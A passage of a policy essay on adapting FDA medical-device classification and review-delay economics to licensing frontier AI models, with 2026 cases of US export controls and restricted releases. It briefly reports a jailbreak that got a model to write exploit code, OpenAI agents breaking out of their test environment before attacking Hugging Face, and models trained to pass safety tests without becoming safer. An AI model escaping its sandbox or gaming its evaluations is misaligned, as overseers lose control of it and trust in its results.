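### Devices with no predicate, and devices already on sale

A new type of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in Class III, even if it is harmless. Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to deal with this. A company can ask the FDA to put its device in Class I or II by showing that general or special controls are enough to make it safe and effective. The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) explains that if the agency agrees, the device can serve as a predicate, and later makers can use the 510(k) route.

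When Congress passed the main device law in 1976, it also let high-risk types already on sale stay on the market until the FDA called for PMA applications. New devices equivalent to them could enter with a 510(k). The FDA was slow to settle the status of these older types, and it didn't announce until 1999 that one of them, a vascular graft, would move from Class III to Class II. For 23 years, products that had never gone through a full safety review could serve as the standard for new ones.

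### Evidence from devices that changed class

Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved a device type to a lower class. The study covers 12 types that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I, mainly in 1996 and 1998. Rogers compared each with similar types that stayed in the same class. For instance, if patents rose by 14 a year for the devices that moved and by two for the others, the estimated effect of the move would be 12 more patents a year.

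Rogers used three comparison groups. One consisted of devices with similar records before the change, another of devices for similar medical problems, and the third of devices that the FDA reclassified only later. When the agency moved daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II, for example, extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III and provided a natural comparison. These are the results with the first group, which Rogers prefers:

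| Outcome per device type, per year | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.25 before, up 11.62 | 16.46 before, up 10.35 (not statistically significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 before, up 3.00 | No data, since most Class I devices need no submission |
| New firms | 0.07 before, up 0.42 (first-time FDA applicants) | 7.45 before, up 5.38 (firms new to patenting) |
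| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down roughly 30% |
| Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 before, up 2.97 | 0.14 before, down 1.77 |

Moving device types from Class III to Class II increased entry by new firms. A typical device type attracted one first-time applicant every 14 years before the move and one every two years afterwards. Firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced, though the inexperienced firms started from a low base. The inexperienced firms do not seem to have been subsidiaries of large companies. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants after a 2008 reclassification and found that only one was a subsidiary.

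The safety results are less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Rogers reports no consistent rise in serious events after moves to Class II, because most of the estimates are too imprecise. But the estimated increase in hospitalizations is about three a year for each device type in all three comparisons, and it is statistically significant in the preferred one. Some of the increase may reflect more patients using the devices. Rogers could match only three of the 12 device types to counts of medical procedures, too few to tell whether the risk to each patient rose.

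When devices moved to Class I, reported harm fell, which Rogers attributes to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers some protection in court, and they lost it when their devices no longer needed clearance. Larger firms, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy, made the greatest safety gains. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers already had no such protection, and safety did not change.

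Another possible explanation is that the FDA's database of adverse events expanded during the 1990s, as Matthew Fiedler pointed out in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier draft. Reports from manufacturers, for instance, entered the database only in 1996, about when many devices moved to Class I. The estimated fall in hospitalizations is also much larger than the number reported beforehand, so it depends on how fast reports grew for the comparison devices. The 2015 result doesn't settle the matter, because reporting rules were no longer changing in this way by then, so Fiedler's explanation would also predict no effect.

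Both researchers caution against applying the results to riskier products. The FDA chose relatively safe devices to reclassify, and Fiedler thinks the Class III results probably do not extend to other devices in that class. Rogers also finds that safety outcomes were better for older technologies. In the fitted estimates, moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops increasing the share of serious events once the type is about 30 years old. That figure is uncertain because it rests on few device types, but frontier models are much newer than that. The study is good evidence that strict review keeps small firms out, but it does little to show that a government could safely relax review for a technology this new.

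### Recalls and the missing denominator

A well-known criticism of the 510(k) route comes from Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen's *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011). They looked up how each device in the FDA's highest-risk category of recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Of 113 recalled devices, 80 had gone through the 510(k) process and 21 through PMA (MedCity News, 2011). Zuckerman (2011) told a Senate committee that more than three in four had either gone through the 510(k) process or needed no review.

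These counts don't show which route is safer, because far more devices take the 510(k) route. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* counted 48,402 clearances between 1996 and 2009, so 80 recalls is about one for every 600 clearances, although the two periods don't match exactly. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the FDA reviewed only about 1% of devices through PMA, yet those devices made up 19% of the recalls.

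PMA devices therefore had more recalls for dangerous faults relative to their number, but this doesn't show that the 510(k) route is safer either. A faulty pacemaker is more likely to kill someone than a faulty thermometer, however carefully the FDA reviewed it. A fair test would compare similar devices under different rules, as Rogers tried to do.

The recall study shows that the FDA sorted some devices badly. At least 80 products that could cause serious harm or death went through a process meant for low and moderate risks. An AI authority could make the same mistake, so it should be able to move a model to a higher class when new evidence appears.

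### Three classes for AI models

A similar scheme for AI could combine the tiers of regulation already described. Every developer would register its models and report serious incidents, as a counterpart to general controls. What it had to do before release would depend on the model's class:

| Class | Models covered | Before release | Sample model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Those that add little to the risk of a catastrophe | Registration | Birch's customer-service model |
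| II | Those no more dangerous than a model the authority has already reviewed | A filing that shows this, then a 30-day wait | Alder's general-purpose model |
| III | Those with a dangerous capability beyond any reviewed model, or with weaker safeguards | Approval based on the developer's own evidence | Cedar's next flagship |

Birch is a small company whose model took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Models below 10^25 operations would start in Class I, so Birch would register and launch the same day. The authority could move the model to a higher class if tests showed, for instance, unusual skill in biology.

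Models above 10^25 operations would go through a published set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose one test consists of 100 difficult hacking tasks. The best model that the authority has fully reviewed solves 40 of them, and scores up to 45 count as equivalent. Alder's model solves 42, scores no higher than the reviewed model on the other tests and has similar safeguards, so it falls in Class II. Alder files on August 1 and launches on September 1.

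Cedar is an incumbent, and its new model solves 70 of the tasks. No reviewed model comes close, so Cedar must show that its safeguards keep the extra risk acceptably low before it can release the model.

A model's class also depends on how the developer releases it. If Alder published its weights, users could remove the safeguards, so a comparison with a hosted model would be weak evidence of safety. The model would belong in Class III unless the authority had already approved a model with published weights and similar capabilities.

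The scheme also needs a De Novo route. The standard tests might not suit a model built in an unfamiliar way, and the model would start in Class III because there would be nothing to compare it with. Its developer should be able to ask for a lower class and get an answer by a fixed deadline.

### Where the comparison with devices breaks down

A device's class depends on its intended use. The FDA gives the example of a scalpel, which is intended for cutting tissue but might have a more specific use on its label, such as making incisions in the cornea. Regulators can ask what could go wrong in that use and test for it. A general-purpose model isn't limited to a particular use, and a developer could describe almost any model as a writing assistant to get it into Class I. The sample scheme therefore sorts models by what they can do, regardless of how the developer describes them.

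Sorting models into risk classes is difficult because officials have to know which capabilities to test. The FDA has authorized more than 1,300 devices that use AI, according to Emergo by UL, but each has a defined medical purpose. That experience should help more with specialized products than with general-purpose models.

Equivalence is also less informative for AI models than for medical devices. Two contact lenses made of similar materials will probably fail in similar ways, but two models with the same hacking score may differ greatly in an area that nobody tested. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, there may be nothing equivalent to compare it with. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, would probably have needed a full review under any sensible version of this scheme because of its hacking abilities.

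If the margin is five tasks and each new model can serve as a predicate, developers could also move from 40 tasks to 45, then 50, and reach Cedar's 70 in six steps without a full review of any model. The law should require every comparison to use a model that has been through full review. Alder's model, which solves 42 tasks, would then not raise the limit for the next applicant.

The same rule would apply to models already on sale when the law took effect. Under the 1976 approach, all of them could serve as predicates, however dangerous. It would be safer to choose a few as reference models and review those first, so that challengers could compare their own models with them from the start.

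Updates would strain the system more than they do in medicine. Emergo by UL counts 2,210 supplements to existing PMAs in 2025, against 41 new approvals. The FDA aims to review some minor changes within 90 days. If Alder released an update every month and each took 90 days to review, three would always be waiting and customers would get every improvement three months late. It would be more practical to let Alder rerun the tests itself, submit the results and release the update immediately, provided the scores stayed within the limits for the model's class.

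There are also far fewer frontier models than medical devices. The FDA received 4,151 510(k)s in fiscal 2025, so standard routes save it much work. A class of frontier models might have only two or three members, and officials would probably examine each one separately whatever the statute called the process. Classes would mainly help developers like Alder, by giving them a shorter review and a clear idea of what to expect.

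### Who pays to be first

Equivalence review makes entry cheaper for later companies because the first has already produced much of the evidence. A De Novo request for a medical device costs almost seven times as much as a 510(k) and takes longer, but later makers of the same type of device can then use the cheaper route. Some companies have tried to open that route sooner. Rogers describes how Centocor, after winning a PMA for one tumor test, petitioned the FDA to move such tests to a lower class, probably so that its later products could use the 510(k).

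For frontier AI, equivalence review would usually help challengers, since incumbents tend to reach new capabilities first. Suppose full approval costs $30 million and an equivalence review costs $5 million. Alder, which expects a $25 million profit before review costs, could afford to enter as a follower, while Cedar would pay the $30 million.

If Alder made the breakthrough itself, the cost of full approval would exceed that profit. Rivals could then use Alder's approval to release similar models for $5 million each, further reducing the value of Alder's business. A challenger with a new idea would therefore face the heaviest burden, and the public would lose the competitor most likely to offer something different.

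Legislators could spread this cost by making followers repay part of it. If three followers each paid Alder $6 million, its net cost of approval would fall to $12 million, well below its expected profit, and each follower would spend $11 million in total. But Alder would still have to raise the full $30 million at the start, and the followers might never appear, so a public subsidy for a challenger's first review would be more reliable.

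Followers also need access to the evidence. The FDA took about ten years to announce the change for daily-wear contact lenses, partly because the key safety data were in confidential PMA files that the agency could not use. An AI law should let the authority publish each approved model's test scores and use the rest of the safety evidence to set standards for later models, while keeping the weights and design secret. Otherwise Alder would have to prove that its model was equivalent to a rival's without knowing how the rival's model had performed.

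## Working out what approval delay costs a challenger

A review can keep a challenger out of the market by taking too long, even if the model passes every test. While the company waits, it pays for staff and chips, loses sales and falls behind rivals that keep improving. It may also have to raise money on worse terms.

Alder's $200 million budget is small for a frontier developer, so this example uses a larger imaginary challenger, Elm, which has just finished its first model. Elm has $1.2 billion in cash and spends $100 million a month. It expects the model to sell for nine months before better ones replace it.

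### Four formulas

Let *D* be the wait in months, counting 30 days as one month.

**Spending while waiting** is *B* × *D*, where *B* is monthly spending. A 30-day wait uses $100 million, or 8% of Elm's cash, and a 90-day wait uses $300 million, or 25%. Computing may also cost more per month if Elm can't predict its launch date and has to rent chips on short contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals.

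**Lost sales** are *S* × *D*, where *S* is average monthly sales minus the cost of running the model. If the model will be obsolete by a fixed date, the wait removes a share *D*/*L* of its sales period, where *L* is its commercial life in months. Elm loses a ninth of its sales period to a 30-day wait and a third to a 90-day wait. Suppose *S* is $120 million.

**The lost lead** matters because a model usually sells best when it is new. Let *g* be the number of points the best models gain each month on a capability index, and *v* the monthly sales Elm loses for each point. Elm's sales fall by *vg* every month, so the months it spends waiting would have had above-average sales. The extra loss is *vgD*(*L* − *D*)/2. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, or about 1.17 a month. If *v* is $8 million, Elm's monthly sales would start at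 $162 million and fall to $78 million by the end of the ninth month.

This probably understates the loss, because customers who choose a rival during the wait may stay with it. *Why launching a new drug first is key* (Medlyn, 2015) describes research in which David Ridley found that drug companies that launch late end up with a much smaller market share, even if they advertise just as much.

**More expensive finance** adds *R* × *i* × *T* to the cost of delay, where *R* is the extra money Elm raises because of the wait, *i* is the extra annual return investors demand, and *T* is the number of years until Elm repays them. If Elm raises enough to replace the cash it spent while waiting, pays ten extra percentage points a year and repays after two years, this adds 20% of that cash. Uncertainty about the approval standard would raise *i* further.

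| Cost to Elm | Formula | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending while waiting | *BD* | $100 million | $300 million |
| Lost sales | *SD* | $120 million | $360 million |
| Lost lead | *vgD*(*L* − *D*)/2 | $37 million | $84 million |
| Costlier finance | *RiT* | $20 million | $60 million |

The last three rows add up to $177 million for the shorter wait and $504 million for the longer one. The first row shows how quickly Elm is running out of cash, but it doesn't belong in the total, because Elm would have spent that money in those months anyway.

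With no wait, Elm would expect $1.08 billion in sales against $900 million in spending, a surplus of $180 million. A 30-day wait would eliminate nearly all of that surplus, and a 90-day wait would produce a loss of $324 million. The sales and finance figures are illustrative, and a more profitable challenger could survive a longer wait.

### If rivals wait too

Those totals assume that Elm waits and its rivals don't. If every new model waits 30 days, the models that will replace Elm's also arrive 30 days later. Elm still gets its nine months of sales but has to pay for an extra month before sales begin. Including the finance cost, the delay then costs Elm $120 million instead of $177 million. A 90-day wait for everyone would cost Elm $360 million, which is still twice its expected surplus.

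A wait will rarely affect all competitors equally, because some are in other countries. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best model with published weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. An American waiting period would not delay Z.ai's next model.

### How long a model really sells

Nine months is probably a generous estimate for a model that sells because it is among the best. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time there was about seven weeks. A 90-day wait would be longer than that. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 31, 2025, with the highest score up to then, and OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later, so Google's model would never have led if Google alone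 had waited 30 days.

A model can keep selling after it loses first place, so its later ranking is a better guide to its commercial life. AIgazine's *AI Models Are Losing Their Crown After Just 35 Days*, citing an analysis by the ranking site LMArena, reports that most former leaders fall out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten after about seven.

Customers also switch models quickly. Tunguz (2026), an investor, studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and found that a model keeps at most about 40% of its users by the fifth month, and often far fewer. Switching is easy on OpenRouter, so a bank that has built a model into its own software would probably keep it longer. Tunguz also puts the median gap between large advances at about 3.5 months, so Elm's model would face two or three of them in nine months.

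If the model sells for only five months, a 30-day wait removes a fifth of its sales period and a 90-day wait removes three-fifths. A cheap model might lose less, since its customers care less about rank.

### What an incumbent loses

An incumbent can fairly reply that delay costs it more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would bring in a tenth of that daily revenue, a 30-day wait would cost about $554 million, three times Elm's total. An incumbent also releases models more often. Three such waits in a year would cost it almost $1.7 billion, while Elm would wait once.

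Incumbents also have large fixed commitments. Nolan reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and much of that will be due even if a model launches late. A delay would also affect far more customers than a challenger's would. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company was holding back its newest model for six weeks to improve its safeguards, and he described such delays as "costly" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

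But Anthropic could choose to wait because it could afford to. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and $554 million is about 0.4% of that. Even if a 30-day wait stopped all of Anthropic's sales, the lost revenue would be less than 4% of those funds. Elm's $177 million is 15% of its cash.

In practice an incumbent keeps selling its earlier models while a new one is held up, but Elm would have nothing to sell. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers in June 2026 after the Commerce Department restricted their export. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that this happened only days after their launch, and that OpenAI then limited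 its own new model to customers the administration had approved. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% the next quarter.

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that such episodes could damage its reputation with customers and investors. The four formulas leave out this damage. Elm would face the same risk, and would have no record of reliable service to reassure customers and investors.

The burden of a delay on a company is the total cost of the wait divided by the money the company has available to absorb it. A challenger suffers more than its competitor if its burden is higher, and it will probably stay out of the market if the cost exceeds the profit it expected. An independent challenger usually faces at least one of these problems, but one that belongs to a rich technology company may face neither.

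### Evidence from drug review

Elm is worse off if officials also take longer to review applications from newcomers. Researchers have studied for decades whether this happens in drug approval, but there is no comparable record for frontier AI yet.

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the agency had approved more than 40% of applications from the largest firms but only 15% of those from small firms. Unlike most earlier studies, this one included drugs the FDA had not approved, which raised the estimated effect of firm size by about 250%.

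Carpenter and colleagues attribute 30% to 55% of the large firms' advantage to the agency's familiarity with them. A firm with about six more past submissions than another could expect approval three months sooner, when the average wait was about 25 months. The researchers argue that an official who approves a dangerous drug cannot undo the damage to the agency's reputation, so officials have reason to wait until the evidence is clear. They need less time to judge a company they know, so a familiar firm can benefit even if its safety record is slightly worse than average.

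The study found little sign that political influence was responsible. Lobbying had no consistent effect once the researchers accounted for past submissions, and foreign firms got faster approvals than American ones. In AI licensing, a rule against lobbying would therefore not remove an advantage that honest, cautious reviewers create.

Being late to a market also slowed approval. Zucker, Carpenter and co-authors (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, studied 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. They ranked each drug by its order of entry into the market for a disease. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of that rank added 3.6 months to the expected approval time. This seems to be mainly because patients press harder for the first treatment than for later ones, so officials have less reason to hurry.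 Elm could face a similar delay if its potential customers already use an incumbent's model and see no need to campaign for another.

Regulators may also ask more of later products because they know more about the earlier ones. *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (University of Texas at Austin, 2020) summarizes Francisco Polidoro's study of 291 drugs. More than half of new drugs took over 20 months to win approval when the FDA had more information about existing drugs for the condition, compared with only 20% when it had less. Knowledge of earlier models should shorten an equivalence review, but it won't do so automatically.

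Mary Olson's research suggests that better rules can reduce the newcomer's disadvantage. Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, found that between 1990 and 1992 the FDA approved drugs faster from specialized firms and those that spent heavily on research. Olson thinks reviewers treated these traits as signs of a good application. Larger and more experienced firms also got faster reviews. Congress introduced fees and review targets in 1992. Olson (2000) compared drugs approved from 1990 to 1995 in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms* and found that differences between firms mattered less after the reform. In the first three years after it, only foreign ownership still had a clear effect.

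Later evidence suggests that the reform probably helped newcomers without making them equal to established firms. In the data that Carpenter and colleagues used, the effect of past submissions halved after 1992, and the advantage of size hardly changed. *Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of 839 applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, found that firms with higher scientific status still got faster approvals. The blog post *FDA Serves Status* quotes closely related research that puts the gap at roughly 200 days between a firm in the top 15% and a typical one.

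These studies can't fully separate favorable treatment from better applications, and drug reviews take much longer than any wait now under discussion for AI. But a successful drug can sell for many years, so a three-month delay loses it a small part of its sales, while Elm would lose a third.

### What the remedies are worth

In its first month of waiting, Elm loses about $5.9 million a day. That gives a rough price for anything that shortens the review.

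A deadline is valuable only if missing it has consequences. The FDA had a 180-day target from 1962 but seldom met it (Olson 2002, *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*). Under the 1992 law, the agency promised to review the most novel drugs within six months and others within 12, and it risked losing its fee income after five years if it failed. Olson found that review times fell by 34% to 35% after accounting for the agency's larger budget and changes in its workload. A similar cut to a 90-day AI review would save about a month, worth roughly $164 million to Elm. Congress could also make clearance automatic when the regulator misses a deadline.

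Deadlines can lead to rushed decisions. FDA approvals bunched up just before the new deadlines, and those drugs had substantially different safety records from drugs approved at other times. Cutting tests short could also hurt Elm. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, finds in a theoretical model that when firms test only briefly before applying, regulators are more likely to reject good products from small firms and approve bad ones from large firms. When firms test for a long time, the pattern reverses. A deadline should therefore limit how long officials take, without limiting the tests Elm may run beforehand.

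The authority also needs enough reviewers to meet its deadlines. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that each 100 additional FDA staff were associated with reviews 3.3 months shorter. Carpenter and his colleagues thought the amount of funding mattered more than whether it came from fees. Olson is more skeptical of money alone, because earlier budget increases did little to speed up reviews. A legislature can provide both staff and a deadline. Twenty more evaluators at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, less than Elm loses in two days of delay.

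Rolling submission lets a developer file each part of its application as soon as it is ready. Elm could submit its security plan during training and its final test results afterwards. If officials needed 12 of their 30 days for the earlier documents, the wait after training would fall to 18 days and Elm would save about $70 million. The authority would waste some work on models that never reach the market. If each early review cost $500,000 and developers abandoned one model in four, the waste would average $125,000 per application, which is easily worth paying for a saving of that size.

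The authority could save a developer more by reviewing its model during testing. Suppose Elm needs 30 days for its own tests, and reviewers work alongside its staff and then need only five more days. This would save Elm about $147 million compared with a 30-day review after testing. Five reviewers would cost around $208,000 for the month at the same assumed salary.

Drug regulators already do something like this. Since 2012, the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy program has given companies advice from senior officials throughout the development of promising drugs for serious conditions. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes research showing that the program shortened the time to market while maintaining safety standards. But the program selects drugs that already look much better than existing treatments, so an AI version with the same entry test could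 exclude ordinary challengers. Officials would also have to check that the final model was the same as the one they tested.

Incumbents may get these benefits first. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. If the authority relied on the evaluators' work, it would be familiar with Anthropic's systems before Elm had filed anything. The authority should offer first-time applicants a reviewer from the start of training, so that it can become familiar with their systems too.

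Fee waivers are the least useful remedy for a company of Elm's size, because a $1 million fee costs it about as much as four hours of delay. Waivers matter more to smaller developers. According to FDA history, the agency's commissioner feared in the 1950s that fees would discourage small companies from applying at all. But if the authority cut staff to make up for the lost fees, the longer wait could easily cost challengers more than the waiver saved them.

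The order in which models are reviewed can affect a challenger's costs much more than the fee does. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that an evaluator handles two models at a time and takes 20 days on each, but that an incumbent files four models in the morning and Elm files that afternoon. If the authority takes them strictly in order, Elm gets its answer on day 60. If no developer could start another model while a different developer's first was waiting, Elm would get its answer on day 40 and save about $111 million.

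The incumbent's fourth model would then finish on day 60 instead of day 40. If that model would bring in $18.5 million a day, the 20-day delay would cost the incumbent $370 million, far more than Elm saves. An authority trying to minimize the total dollar cost of waiting would therefore usually review the incumbent first, and would keep doing so as the incumbent grew. The incumbent can reduce its loss by filing its least valuable model last, but Elm can't because it has only one model to file.

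For the same reason, the authority shouldn't sell faster reviews. Ridley and colleagues proposed the federal vouchers that speed up drug reviews, which companies can sell to one another. If faster AI reviews were for sale, an incumbent could nearly always outbid Elm. A better rule would give each developer one place in the queue at a time and require the authority to publish separate waiting times for first-time and repeat applicants, including those still waiting.

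## Choosing between fixed tests and official judgment

Elm could plan for a 30-day review if it knew what its model had to do to pass. It would be worse off under a law that simply required officials to approve the models they considered safe, even if they always answered within 30 days. A legislature has to decide how much of the approval decision to settle in advance, through a published test with a pass mark, and how much to leave to officials.

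### What a challenger loses when it can't predict the answer

Alder, the smaller of the two imaginary challengers, plans to spend $200 million on a project with an expected value of $225 million. Suppose officials unpredictably refuse 15% of finished models. The expected value drops to about $191 million, less than Alder would spend, so it never starts the project, even without any delay. Any risk of refusal above 11% has the same effect.

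A published test that failed the same 15% of models would do less damage, because Alder could run it on early versions. If Alder learned after spending $50 million that its model would fail, it could stop there, which would bring its expected spending to $177.5 million and make the project worth starting. In practice it would probably fix the fault and carry on. The advantage is smaller if a dangerous capability appears only at the end of training, as sometimes happens.

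Discretion also makes the timing harder to predict. Elm has 12 months of cash, so a fixed 36-day wait would use a tenth of it. If officials instead cleared nine models in ten immediately and held the other for a year while they decided, the average wait would still be about 36 days, but Elm would have a one-in-ten chance of going bankrupt.

If the criteria are unwritten, the best way to learn them is to ask the people who apply them. A company with a Washington office and a history of working with those officials can do this easily, while Elm may not know whom to call. An official who doesn't have to explain a refusal can also use it to punish a critic, favor a friend's company or extract a concession on another subject. This also hurts honest officials, because outsiders can't tell their decisions from dishonest ones.

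### The case for discretion

Fixed tests have serious faults too, and OpenAI ran into one when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models it previewed in June 2026. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own, so it stayed below the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI still added stronger safeguards and released the model in phases, partly because benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

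Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. If every new model solves 95 of 100 hacking tasks, the test no longer separates a worrying model from a very dangerous one. Developers can also train for a test, even without cheating. Engineers fix the failures they can see, so a model may learn to refuse the test's questions without becoming any safer when someone rephrases them.

New dangers are the hardest problem for fixed tests, because a test covers only what its designers thought of. A model could pass a test of whether it helps strangers with cyberattacks and still break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. An experienced reviewer who notices something odd should be able to act on it.

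A fixed rule can also be too strict. Anthropic believes that no developer can yet make a model that resists all jailbreaks (techniques for getting around its safeguards). A rule that barred any model with a known jailbreak might therefore bar every model. Someone has to judge how serious each jailbreak is, or write a test that measures it.

### How published guidelines changed device reviews

The best evidence on unwritten criteria comes from medical devices. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first companies to enter the market with a new type of high-risk device with those that followed. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

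Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, and that they fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines. Much of the pioneers' extra wait seems to have come from the lack of a settled way to judge their devices, rather than from officials needing time to understand new technology. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they were least able to bear the wait, though they may have stayed away for other reasons, such as the cost of clinical trials.

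In drug approval the pattern is reversed, and early entrants get faster decisions. A likely reason is that drug companies already know what kind of trial the FDA expects, even for a new drug, whereas a new type of device may have no agreed test. Frontier models are more like devices in this respect. Official judgment may be unavoidable for the first model with a new capability, but if the authority writes down what it learned, the second developer will know what it expects.

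### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American officials exercised wide discretion over two companies' models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, under the export control laws, to stop giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

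In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided evidence only verbally. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

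Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Commerce had not put similar controls on GPT-5.5.

This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a lot of money at stake. Officials may have had evidence they didn't share. But without published reasons or standards, outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified.

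The lack of reasons for the June order also left room for suspicion, and some observers saw the order as further punishment of Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company is challenging in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had described its product as a weapon so often that the government came to believe it.

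Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with officials. It trained a new classifier (a smaller model that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated research teams and a large amount of computing power.

On June 26 the government partly lifted the controls, allowing Mythos to return to a group of American organizations, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at more than 100. It lifted the rest on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the June 12 order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. There was no published test that Fable had failed on June 12 or passed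 on June 30.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The controls on Anthropic were still in place when two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

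OpenAI began the limited preview the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies were included and that the government had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. It called the preview a short-term step and objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

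CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation center, then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said on July 7 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model widely on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to Executive Order 14409, the June order that rules out mandatory licensing. The following week, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organizations could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that report, includes another official's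 statement that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases.

### The unpublished framework

The June order called for a voluntary review framework, which might have replaced these negotiations with known rules. The White House finished it by the August 1 deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials wouldn't disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. Officials briefed selected companies on August 4, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation remained uninformed.

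Some details leaked. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models are exempt. The Next Web reported that the hacking benchmarks and the coverage threshold are classified and that officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate".

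There are good reasons to classify some of this. Publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers, and secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the questions. But a developer could know the threshold without learning any of the questions. The White House had not published the framework as of October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what was still unknown.

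### The White House Accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The pact sets out four layers of checks, some by outside evaluators and independent board members, and mentions possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

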